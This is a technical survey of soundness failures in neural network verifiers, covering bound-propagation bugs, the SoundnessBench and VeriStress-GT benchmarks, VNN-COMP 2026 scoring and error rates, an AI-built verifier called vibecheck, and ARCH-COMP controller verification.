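Linear bounds are tighter than intervals on the small network from the first section, where h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and y = h₁ + h₂. For x between −1 and 1, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for h₁ and (1 − x)/2 for h₂. The x terms cancel when these are added, so y ≤ 1. Intervals gave only y ≤ 2 and needed a split to prove y < 1.5, but linear bounds prove it without one.

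The rule for combining these lines is easy to get wrong. An upper bound on a sum uses the upper line of every neuron with a positive weight and the lower line of every neuron with a negative weight. If the output were −h₁ − h₂, the correct upper bound would use both lower lines. With α = 0, that bound is 0, which the output reaches at x = 0. Code that ignores the sign and uses the upper lines computes a bound of −1, and would falsely verify that the output always stays below −0.5.

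A rule is sound if it holds for every possible input range and every value in that range, so a few test runs can't prove a rule sound. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing such rules and a checker for them. To test the checker, its developers put random errors into existing rules, such as a plus for a minus, a minimum for a maximum, a lower bound for an upper one, or the wrong neuron. The checker caught the errors in every type of operation, usually within a second for basic operations. But it only checks rules written in its own language, so it won't catch any errors in a verifier's optimised code for the same rule.

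### Splits and calls to an optimiser

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem, either on an unstable neuron or on the range of an input. Repeated splits form a tree, and *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that the verdict is UNSAT only when every path through the tree ends in UNSAT. The code must track every open case and keep each case's bounds separate. In the small network, h₂ = 0 holds for x ≥ 0, and a program that reuses this bound for x < 0 will miss any violation there.

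Some verifiers pass part of the work to a general-purpose optimiser, often the commercial program Gurobi. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can restate the whole query as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard encoding gives each unstable neuron h = ReLU(z) a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

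The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0, so the encoding is exact as long as the bounds l and u that the verifier computed earlier are correct. If x ranges from −2 to 1, y reaches 2 and breaks the limit of 1.5. But if an earlier bug recorded 1 instead of 2 as the upper bound for h₂'s input, the constraints rule out every x below −1. The optimiser then correctly reports that the program it received has no solution, and the verifier returns a false UNSAT.

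The verifier must also interpret the optimiser's result, which can be that no solution exists, that time ran out, or that there were numerical problems. A verifier that treats a timeout or numerical problem as proof that no solution exists will also return false UNSATs.

### Counterexamples that attacks miss

Most verifiers start with an attack, a search for counterexamples that takes much less computation than a proof. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random allowed input and repeatedly steps in the direction that most weakens the correct answer. If the attack succeeds, the verifier returns SAT without running any of its proof code. A test for false UNSATs therefore needs counterexamples that attacks don't find.

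In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have known counterexamples. Each network sorts inputs into two classes, and the property is robustness, meaning that the class stays the same when no input value changes by more than ε. The data are random numbers with random labels. For each network, they picked ten inputs and placed a counterexample near each by changing every value by 98% to 100% of ε, which puts the counterexample close to a corner of the box of allowed inputs.

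Training has two objectives. The first makes the network misclassify the planted point by a small margin. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, this objective no longer increases the lead, because a larger one would make the point easier for an attack to find. The second is adversarial training. In each round, a PGD attack searches for the most harmful change to each input, and the network learns to classify the changed input correctly. This removes the easy counterexamples but works against the first objective, and correcting one attack often undid the correction of an earlier one. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the attacks from up to 300 recent rounds together. In their comparison, training on only the latest attack produced no hidden counterexamples.

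After training, Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger attacks, including PGD with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted point whose neighbourhood yielded a counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they measured, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, which helps to explain why attacks miss them. The benchmark also includes 260 queries without planted counterexamples, so that a developer can't assume every UNSAT is wrong.

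Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per query. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting on neurons and once on inputs. The paired numbers in the table follow that order.

| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | False UNSATs, α,β-CROWN | False UNSATs, NeuralSAT | False UNSATs, Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
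| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| The other 21 networks | 166 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues report percentages, which hide large differences in the number of queries behind them. The 100% for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on the first network is based on a single query, while Marabou's 100% on the tanh network is based on ten.

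Two other entrants, PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou, don't support the transformer networks but returned no false UNSATs on the other 186 queries. This is almost no evidence of soundness for the pooling and tanh networks, because neither tool proved any ordinary queries on them. The results therefore don't show whether Marabou's developers had fixed the tanh problem by 2024. The evidence is stronger for networks with one convolutional layer, where the 2024 Marabou proved 18 of 40 ordinary queries and returned no false UNSATs on the 36 with a hidden counterexample.

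### Average pooling in auto_LiRPA

The false UNSATs on the pooling networks all came from one mistake in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of the values in each window. The distance the window moves each time is called the stride. The library's code was written for the case where the stride equals the window size, so that windows never overlap. When windows did overlap, it computed wrong bounds without a warning.

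For example, average pooling over the row a, b, c, d with a window of 2 and a stride of 1 gives (b + c)/2 as its second output. A program that assumes a stride of 2 computes (c + d)/2 instead. If b and c each range from 0 to 1 and a and d are 0, the true second output reaches 1 when b and c are both 1, but the program's upper bound is 0.5. The program therefore wrongly returns UNSAT when asked whether the second output stays below 0.8.

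The assumption often did no harm because many networks use equal settings, which are the default in PyTorch, the framework auto_LiRPA is built on. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have exposed the error, because both tools get their bounds from auto_LiRPA. SuperSimple, the minimal baseline at VNN-COMP 2026, also uses the library. A comparison can therefore include fewer independent checks than tools. The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed the bug with the help of Zhou and colleagues' test cases, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT adopted the fix.

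### Marabou on tanh and transformer networks

Marabou's errors had already appeared at VNN-COMP 2023, in a benchmark of vision transformers, image networks built from the same attention layers as language models. Marabou returned UNSAT on every query, and no other entrant found a counterexample to any of them. The proposers had removed nearly all queries with findable counterexamples, along with those that simple bounds could prove. Ladner and colleagues repeat the proposers' warning that, because of this filtering, the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. Marabou's perfect score later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how the tool used an external solver.

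On SoundnessBench's two transformer networks, the 2023 version of Marabou returned UNSAT for all 20 ordinary queries and for 19 of the 20 with a planted counterexample, so its verdict had almost nothing to do with whether the property held. On the tanh networks, it returned ten false UNSATs for the larger one and none for the smaller, which had eight planted counterexamples.

Marabou's developers suspect that the problem comes from its interaction with Gurobi's engine for quadratic programs, which contain products of variables as well as linear terms. That would fit the transformer result, since attention layers multiply computed values together, but nobody has identified the specific cause. The fault could lie in Gurobi, or equally in how Marabou wrote the program or read Gurobi's output.

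### Networks that are robust by construction

SoundnessBench tests whether a verifier accepts false properties. VeriStress-GT instead uses true properties that are hard to prove. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) present it in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* as a set of nine recipes for building networks, with an argument that each network is robust. Each recipe has settings that make robustness harder to verify without changing the correct verdict.

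One recipe puts a layer in front of the network that removes all variation in the input. For an input x between −1 and 1, take

g(x) = 3 + ReLU(−1 − x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Both ReLU terms are 0 throughout the range, so g(x) is always 3. The network that follows, however large, receives the same value every time and returns the same class. A person can find the correct verdict by running that network once. Four of the five verifiers in the study proved all five queries of this kind in an average of under six seconds, and the fifth, nnenum, could not read the networks.

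Another recipe exploits the weakness of bounds that treat neurons separately. It builds pairs of neurons whose inputs always add up to the same positive number, for example

z₁ = x + 0.1 and z₂ = −x + 0.1

The sum is 0.2, so at least one of the two is always 0.1 or more. The correct class's score is the larger output of the pair or, with several pairs, the smallest of these larger outputs. It therefore never falls below 0.1, while the other classes score 0. But if x runs from −1 to 1, either neuron can be off, and a method that doesn't track the connection between them must also cover the case where both are off. PyRAT proved all 14 queries of this type, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

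Troxell and colleagues ran the verifiers on 225 queries, allowing 600 seconds for each. UNSAT was the expected verdict every time.

| Verifier | UNSAT | False SAT | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The eight false SATs are about 1% of the 773 definite verdicts. The UNSAT column provides little evidence about soundness, because the property is true in every query.

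Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false SATs to numerical tolerances, the small errors that a program accepts when it compares numbers. These cases arose close to a network's exact robustness radius, the smallest change to the input that can alter the class. Several verifiers returned SAT when Troxell and colleagues set the allowed change to 0.999 times the radius. In the small network y = |x| with a limit of 1.5, the exact radius around x = 0 is 1.5. At 0.999 times that radius, y can reach 1.4985, so the property holds by 0.0015. A verifier that ignores differences below 0.002 would report x = 1.4985 as a violation.

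### An "or" that counted only its last part

Troxell and colleagues also made some queries that allowed a change slightly larger than the exact radius, so a counterexample had to exist. These queries exposed a more serious bug in a popular open-source verifier, whose name the researchers withheld to keep their paper anonymous during peer review.

A classifier with five classes fails if any of the four wrong classes beats the correct one, so the query is a list of four alternatives joined by "or". The verdict should be SAT if any alternative has a solution, and UNSAT only if the verifier has ruled out all of them. In a preliminary step that used mixed-integer programming, the verifier went through the list but appeared to return only the result for the last alternative. If the first alternative had a solution and the last did not, the verdict would be UNSAT when it should have been SAT.

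The bug occurred only when the preliminary step was switched on and the query had more than one alternative, with a solution to an earlier one but none to the last. Queries with more than one alternative are common, because they include all robustness queries for classifiers with three or more classes. SoundnessBench could not have found the bug, because its networks have only two classes, so its queries have a single alternative. The developers have since corrected the code, which now returns SAT at the first solution and UNSAT only after every alternative has failed.

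### How secure the known answers are

An answer is useful as ground truth only if it is more reliable than the verifiers under test. Planted counterexamples easily meet this standard, because anyone can run the network on one and check its class. Queries just above the exact radius also meet it, because the optimiser that computes the radius also supplies the input that changes the class.

The expected answers for queries just below the radius are less certain. For 31 of the 225 queries, Troxell and colleagues computed the radius with a mixed-integer program like the one shown earlier, using interval bounds for l and u. The program's encoding of the network is mathematically exact, but the optimiser works with rounded numbers and tolerances. If it returns a radius slightly larger than the true one, a query at 0.9999 times that radius may have a counterexample, and a verifier that finds it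 would be marked wrong for correctly answering SAT.

Tests of verifiers that rely on the same technique give the concern some support. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports tests on networks with planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, failed to detect the backdoor reliably in four of five settings. Networks built to deceive a verifier are a harsher test than ordinary ones, so this result doesn't show that any label in VeriStress-GT is wrong. Evaluating the reported counterexample in exact fractions instead of rounded numbers would settle each disputed case.

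Another 22 queries use networks that compute polynomials. Each is robust if the boundary between the two classes never enters the allowed box. Troxell and colleagues checked this by searching for a boundary point inside the box from 50 random starts, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. SoundnessBench contains 206 counterexamples that a search with 1,000 starts missed, although its networks were trained to hide them and the polynomial networks were not. The labels of the 22 queries are probably correct, but "provably robust" is too strong. The labels of the remaining 172 are backed by written proofs, which hold for real-number arithmetic but don't establish how rounding affects the smallest margins.

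### Encoded puzzles and equivalent networks

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, builds each query by converting a random true-or-false formula into a network with one hidden layer. The formula's known answer provides the ground truth. Each formula is a list of clauses, all of which must hold. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) can encode the clause "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise, so the formula holds when all such neurons output 0.

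The verifier can assign each variable any number between 0 and 1, so the network also has to rule out values such as 0.5. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) does this, because it is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Of the benchmark's 100 formulas, 50 have a solution and 50 don't, so the benchmark can expose both false UNSATs and false SATs. Its networks contain no convolution, pooling or tanh, so it can't reveal errors in the verifier's rules for those operations.

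The version of SoundnessBench at VNN-COMP 2026 has a similar gap. Its 60 queries use two networks made of fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLU neurons, which most tools support, so more tools can take part. But it leaves out pooling, tanh and attention layers, and the original benchmark exposed false UNSATs only in networks with at least one of these.

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes an existing query and makes it harder without changing the answer. It replaces neurons that are always on or always off with unstable ones that have the same combined effect. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) is simply z, and a network can compute the same value as

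z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Both new neurons can be on or off within the range, so the verifier has more cases to consider. A verifier that gives the two versions opposite verdicts has made a mistake, as with the rewritten formulas used to test SMT solvers. ReluSplitter supplied 120 queries for VNN-COMP 2026, derived from older benchmarks such as ACAS Xu.

### Finding the faulty line

A wrong verdict on a network with thousands of neurons doesn't show a developer which line of code to fix. DelBugV, a 2023 tool by Raya Elsaleh and Guy Katz, shrinks the network while ensuring that it still triggers the bug, so the developer has a much smaller network to trace by hand. As Zhou and colleagues point out, DelBugV needs a failing case to start from, so it complements benchmarks like theirs.

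ACT, a verifier by Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui, looks for errors before they reach the verdict. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside the network stay within its computed bounds. In the pooling example, the input b = c = 1 gives a second output of 1, above the computed bound of 0.5, which proves the bound wrong. The check works on any query, even when the property is true and the verdict is correct, and points to the layer where the error first appears. A single run with x = −1 would have revealed the bug in the first section's example of swapped interval ends, where the verdict on the original range was right by luck.

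This kind of check applies only to computed bounds. It would not detect a lost case or a misread list of alternatives, because every bound in those runs may be correct. It can also miss a bound that is slightly too tight if no sample falls in the gap.

### How large a bug has to be

Zhou and colleagues measured how sensitive their benchmark is by deliberately adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. They ran both tools with input splitting on four networks with 36 hidden counterexamples in total.

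The first bug narrowed the allowed input range and the bounds inside the network by a chosen fraction. The tools returned their first false UNSAT only when that fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. Every planted counterexample lies in the outer 2% of the allowed range, so even a 5% cut excludes it. The tools did not return a false UNSAT at these smaller cuts because their bounds were still too loose to prove that the remaining range contained no counterexample.

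The second bug discarded a random share of the new cases after each split. It produced no false UNSAT until that share reached between 38% and 45%, so a verifier that skipped a third of its cases would have passed the test on all four networks. The time limit is the likely reason. Each split creates two cases, and discarding a third of them leaves 1.33 on average, so the number of open cases keeps growing unless the bounds close many of them. A particular counterexample has only about a 2% chance of surviving ten such splits, but the verifier runs out of time and returns no verdict instead of a false UNSAT. On an easier query, where the bounds close most cases quickly, the same bug could soon produce a false UNSAT.

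Zhou and colleagues present these experiments as evidence that the benchmark works, and it does catch gross errors. But the training that hides counterexamples also makes the networks hard to verify, so a moderately faulty verifier can go undetected. A more sensitive test would use false properties that are easy to "prove" once a bug has removed the counterexample.

The benchmarks also can't be used to estimate a verifier's general error rate. Marabou returned 29 false UNSATs out of 206 (14%), but all of them came from three networks, and a benchmark with more transformers would have given a higher figure. The networks are small, with at most 75 inputs in SoundnessBench, and their designers chose them to provoke errors. A clean result rules out the bugs that these networks can trigger within the time limit, but gives little information about layer types, settings or query forms that the benchmark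 doesn't include.

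## Disagreements between tools in competitions

The SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU benchmarks supply known answers for 160 of the 3,373 questions in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. For most of the others, nobody knows the correct verdict in advance, so the organisers have to judge each tool by comparing its verdicts with those of its competitors. According to VNN-COMP's website, the competition grew out of a workshop in 2019, and its yearly results are now the largest public record of disagreements between verifiers.

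### Scoring and the burden of proof

The organisers run every tool on the same questions, on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets none for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. This discourages guessing, but a tool that guesses still gains points on average if its probability p of being marked correct is above 93.75%, because its expected score is 10p − 150(1 − p).

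A wrong verdict can be scored as correct. For a SAT verdict, the organisers run the network themselves on the input from the tool's counterexample, ignoring any output the tool reported with it. If the counterexample is missing or fails this check, the verdict counts as wrong. An UNSAT verdict counts as wrong only if another tool submits a counterexample that passes. Otherwise it earns 10 points, even if the property does not hold.

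The organisers did not always treat the rule for judging conflicting verdicts as fixed. The scoring program in *vnncomp2021 results*, the repository for the 2021 competition, had a setting for it, and anyone could change the setting and recompute the scores.

### Error rates in 2026

Ladner and colleagues list the number of "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for each tool (CE means counterexample). Dividing that number by all the tool's definite verdicts, right or wrong, gives an error rate.

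| Tool | Correct verdicts | Wrong or missing counterexample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |
| vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
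| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |

Agate is a special case because of the bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. The other twelve tools made 180 errors in 24,306 definite verdicts, or 0.74%.

Those 180 errors probably come from far fewer defects. NeuralSAT and nnenum made 140 of them on one benchmark, safeNLP, which uses two small networks that classify sentences. safeNLP supplies 1,080 of the main track's questions, so one defect that affects it can cause most of a tool's errors.

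A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so NeuralSAT's errors lost it all its credit on safeNLP and on SoundnessBench, where it made its other eight errors. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth. α,β-CROWN's only error was also on SoundnessBench, which its own team proposed. It answered 59 of the 60 questions there correctly but came second to vibecheck, which answered 53.

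SobolBox's low error rate shows that these figures are a poor measure of soundness. Its UNSATs are admittedly unsound, yet it received credit for 204 of them and has a lower error rate than four tools, not counting Agate, that try to prove their answers. It answered every question correctly on two benchmarks. Its UNSATs are mostly right because a property is usually true when a thorough search finds no violations, at least on networks with few inputs, but such a search doesn't prove the property.

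### False UNSATs and bad counterexamples

The published tables show that a tool received a penalty but not which verdict it returned. The raw result files contain the verdicts, but the tables alone are enough to classify some of the errors.

If a property is true, a penalised verdict on it must have been SAT, because UNSAT would have counted as correct. If the property is false, the tool returned either an incorrect UNSAT or a SAT with a bad or missing counterexample. For example, one benchmark of handwritten digits distorted by a shear has 64 true properties and 8 false ones. ACT received credit for all 64 true properties and one false one, so its seven penalties must be for the other seven false properties.

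By the same arithmetic, at least 58 of NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP concern false properties. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each settled the whole benchmark, with 418 UNSATs (true properties) and 662 SATs (false ones). NeuralSAT received credit for 390 of the UNSATs, so at most 28 of its penalties can concern true properties.

| Tool | Errors | On false properties | On true properties | Cannot be sorted from the tables |
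|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 94 | at least 65 | 0 or more | up to 29 |
| nnenum | 58 | at least 1 | 0 or more | up to 57 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0 or more | 0 or more | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0 or more | 0 or more | 1 |

At least 76 of the 180 errors are therefore on false properties, and any of these could be a false UNSAT. ACT made three errors on true properties, all of them false SATs on the aircraft benchmark ACAS Xu. Six other tools proved each of those properties.

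SobolBox's two errors are almost certainly false UNSATs, because it returns SAT only after finding a violation. ACT's seven errors probably are too. The simplest explanation of ACT's results on the distorted digits is that it returned UNSAT for 71 of the 72 questions and was right whenever the property was true. ACT's overall error rate is only 0.6%, but it was wrong on seven of the eight false properties in that benchmark, which is more relevant to a user worried about unsafe networks.

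The output bug probably doesn't explain all of Agate's penalties, although they look like the harmless kind. A bug that garbles counterexamples can cause a correct SAT verdict to be penalized, but it doesn't by itself make a tool report violations of true properties. On a power-grid benchmark, Agate received 15 penalties, but α,β-CROWN proved all but seven of the 69 properties, so at least eight of Agate's SAT verdicts were on properties that α,β-CROWN had proved. Two other benchmarks bring the total to at least 14. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, says only that the bug contributed to its poor result.

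### Comparing one year with another

The yearly error counts are not clear evidence of a trend, because much changed between 2025 and 2026. The scoring of right and wrong verdicts did not, and has been the same since 2023. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also describes the same burden of proof and the same practice of recomputing outputs.

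All seven tools that finished in 2025 returned in 2026, along with six that had not taken part the year before. Three of those six (Agate, SuperSimple and ACT) account for 979 of the 1,135 penalties. The main track also grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. NeuralSAT's entry lists the same code version in both years, so if that listing is accurate, any change in its error count comes from the questions or the checking.

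A year's count of false UNSATs can also be too low, as it was in 2023, when Marabou's unsound UNSATs on vision transformers went unpenalised. The count is a minimum, and it depends on how good that year's other tools were at finding counterexamples. If all the tools became better at attacks, the competition would record more errors even if their verification methods had not changed.

### How far a counterexample may miss

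The organisers can check counterexamples, but rounding can affect the result. A tool may find an input that narrowly violates the property in its own arithmetic, while the organisers' software computes an output that narrowly satisfies it. Until 2025 the organisers therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by up to a fixed tolerance.

If a competition allows a tolerance on the inputs, two conflicting verdicts can both count as correct. Take the small network from the first section, which computes y = |x| for x between −1 and 1, and the property that y stays below 1.00005. The property is true because y never exceeds 1, so a sound verifier returns UNSAT. Suppose that the tolerance is 0.0001 and another tool returns SAT with the input x = 1.00008. This input is outside the allowed range by less than the tolerance, and its output of 1.00008 is above the limit,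 so the counterexample is accepted. The second tool has correctly refuted the property over a slightly wider input range than the one the first tool checked.

The effect is larger in steep networks. If the network computed 1000·|x| instead, an input of 1.0001 would push the output 0.1 past its true maximum. The effect is also larger when the allowed input range is narrow. In the vision transformer benchmark, each pixel may change by 1/255, or about 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.0001 would widen the range by about 2.5%.

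In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They run each submitted input on a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and sort the counterexamples into three classes:

| Input | Output in the organisers' run | SAT verdict earns | Can it make another tool's UNSAT wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfies the specification exactly | satisfies it exactly | 10 points | yes |
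| satisfies the specification exactly | misses by at most 0.0001 | 10 points | no |
| anything else | | −150 points | no |

In the example, x = 1.00008 now falls into the last class. But the tool that reported SAT could submit x = 1 instead. This input is allowed, and its output of 1 misses the required 1.00005 by only 0.00005, so the SAT verdict would earn the full 10 points. The new rule protects the tool with the correct UNSAT proof from a penalty, but both tools can still earn full points for contradictory verdicts.

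The 2026 results appear to contain a real case. A new benchmark in the extended track, which holds the less popular benchmarks, has 50 questions about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN received credit for all 50, with 34 UNSATs and 16 SATs. vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 SATs, so each must have answered SAT on at least one question that α,β-CROWN answered with UNSAT. Yet no tool received a penalty. A counterexample in the middle class would explain this. If that is the cause, the property is so close to the boundary that the competition can't establish which tool was right.

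Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The organisers' run of the network also involves rounding, so its results in borderline cases are reproducible but can be wrong.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

When several tools agree on a verdict, its reliability depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose two verifiers each return a false UNSAT on 1% of false properties. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of these properties. If half of each tool's errors come from a library that both use, both are wrong on about 0.5%, fifty times as many.

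Several of the 13 tools entered in 2026 share code, solvers or methods. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all compute bounds with auto_LiRPA. A faulty rule for average pooling in auto_LiRPA once caused two of them to return the same false UNSATs. Four tools list the commercial optimiser Gurobi as a requirement for at least some of their work, and two more can use it. n2v is a Python rewrite of NNV by largely the same people. Bright has its own code but implements the methods behind α,β-CROWN from the same published papers, so it would repeat any mistake in the mathematics but not a programming mistake in α,β-CROWN.

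Tools that share a library can still make different errors. SuperSimple made 14 errors on SAT ReLU, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made none there, so SuperSimple's errors must come from its own code or from how it uses the library.

The ready-made parsers for VNN-LIB 2.0 are another component that tools can share. They should stop tools from reading the same file differently. But once most tools use the same parser, a mistake in it would make them all check the same wrong property, and no disagreement between them would reveal it.

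Majority voting would therefore be a poor way to settle conflicts, because three tools with the same faulty bounds could outvote one tool with a valid counterexample. The burden-of-proof rule avoids this, since one counterexample that passes the check overrides any number of UNSAT verdicts.

### Verdicts that nobody can contradict

The fact that only one tool found a violation is no reason to doubt it. On a benchmark of traffic sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. The organisers checked α,β-CROWN's counterexamples by running the classifiers on them, so those that no other tool found are as well supported as the rest.

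When only one tool returns UNSAT, no other tool's verdict supports it. In a benchmark designed to be difficult, α,β-CROWN took 481 and 298 seconds to return UNSAT on two questions about image classifiers, and no other tool reached a verdict on either. Both verdicts may well be right, given α,β-CROWN's record, but they earned their points because no other tool contradicted them, and the tools that might have done so had run out of time.

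On the vision transformer benchmark in 2026, ACT received credit for UNSAT on all 200 questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, 111 for vibecheck and 70 for PyRAT. This gave ACT first place on that benchmark and reduced α,β-CROWN's score there from 100 to 61.5. On most other benchmarks ACT proved far less than the leaders, and it finished tenth overall. On one set of image classifiers, for example, it proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

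These results resemble Marabou's on the same benchmark in 2023 and ACT's own results on the distorted digits. ACT received seven penalties on the digits, where other tools had counterexamples. The transformer questions have almost no findable counterexamples, so a tool could return UNSAT each time with little risk of a penalty. This doesn't prove that ACT's verdicts are wrong. Its method may suit these networks, and it checks its bounds against sample runs. But up to 77 of the verdicts have no support from any other tool, and it would be unwise to rely on them until someone rechecks them.

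Benchmark designers can keep false UNSAT verdicts from going unnoticed. For CIFAR100, a set of image classifiers, the proposers deliberately kept some questions with known violations, about 18% of the total, to expose unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues also plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth where they exist, so that catching a false UNSAT would no longer depend on a competitor finding the counterexample.

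### vibecheck, a verifier written by an AI model

The runner-up in 2026 was vibecheck, a new tool by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for programming by instructing an AI model, often without reading all the code it writes. vibecheck combines most of the field's known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It scored 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0 and received no penalties in either track.

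The result shows that two people can now build a competitive verifier in a couple of months with help from an AI model. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh with 58 errors. If new verifiers take this little work, developers could make differential testing much more useful by building several and testing them against one another.

Vibecheck's clean record is weaker evidence that it is sound. α,β-CROWN received credit for 1,182 violations in the main track, and vibecheck received no penalty for declaring any of those properties proved. If these were independent trials, zero errors would put the rate of false UNSATs below about 0.25% with 95% confidence, but they are neither independent nor equally hard. On ACAS Xu, vibecheck found most violations in under 1.5 seconds, probably through a quick attack, so those trials don't test its proof code.

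SoundnessBench is a better test because it contains hidden counterexamples. vibecheck found 39 of them, returned UNSAT for 14 questions, none of which was contradicted, and left seven undecided. It also answered all 100 SAT ReLU questions correctly. These are good results for networks made of ordinary layers and ReLU neurons. Neither benchmark contains attention layers, so the results are not evidence for vibecheck's 111 UNSAT verdicts on vision transformers.

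Many of the competition's benchmarks are also several years old, and the organisers publish every tool's verdicts. Anyone developing a new verifier can compare its answers with those verdicts and fix it until they match. This is a sensible way to remove bugs, but it makes later agreement with the established tools weaker evidence that the new verifier is correct. Claude may also have learned from the public code of those tools, so vibecheck could contain some of the same mistakes.

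### Neural network controllers at ARCH-COMP

In VNN-COMP, tools check properties of a network on its own. Another competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for networks that control a physical system, where each output affects the next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network controls a car's acceleration, and the car in front suddenly slows down. The tools check whether, for the next five seconds, the gap between the cars stays at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed.

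To check that a system stays safe, a tool computes an enclosure, a region that should contain every state the system can reach at each moment. If the whole enclosure is safe, the property holds. If part of it is unsafe, the system may still be safe, because the enclosure may be too wide. Two tools therefore don't contradict each other when one proves a property that the other can't.

Violations are harder to confirm than at VNN-COMP. Running a network once takes a fixed sequence of operations, but simulating a car means approximating continuous motion in small steps, and the approximation error could make a run appear to violate the property when it doesn't. CORA therefore simulates random runs and, if one breaks the property, recomputes that run with enclosures guaranteed to contain the true motion. JuliaReach also computes guaranteed enclosures from a single starting point.

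Two tools can reach opposite verdicts without either having a bug if they analyse different systems. In most of these benchmarks, the controller reads the state at intervals, every 0.1 seconds for the car, and holds its output constant in between. The tool immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, so it analyses a different system. For example, let x start at 1 and change at the rate u, with the controller setting u = −3x. If the controller reacts continuously, x shrinks smoothly towards 0. If it reads x once per second, it holds u at −3 for the first second, and x ends up at −2. The property that x stays between −1.5 and 1.5 is therefore true only with the continuous controller.

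ARCH-COMP handles differences between tools more loosely than VNN-COMP does. Sasaki and colleagues aim to show what the tools can do, not to rank them, so wrong answers lose no points. All the tools run on the same hardware in packaged environments, and the code is public. Others can therefore rerun the tools, but a tool with a bug will give the same wrong answer again. The tools also share components with those at VNN-COMP. CROWN-Reach uses auto_LiRPA, and immrax uses the CROWN method for its bounds.

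Comparing enclosures can reveal errors that comparing verdicts misses. Two correct enclosures of the same system at the same moment must overlap, because both contain every state the system can reach at that moment. If one tool put the gap between the cars at 60 to 70 after three seconds and another put it at 72 to 80, at least one would be wrong, even if both had returned UNSAT.

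## Rounding errors in neural network verification

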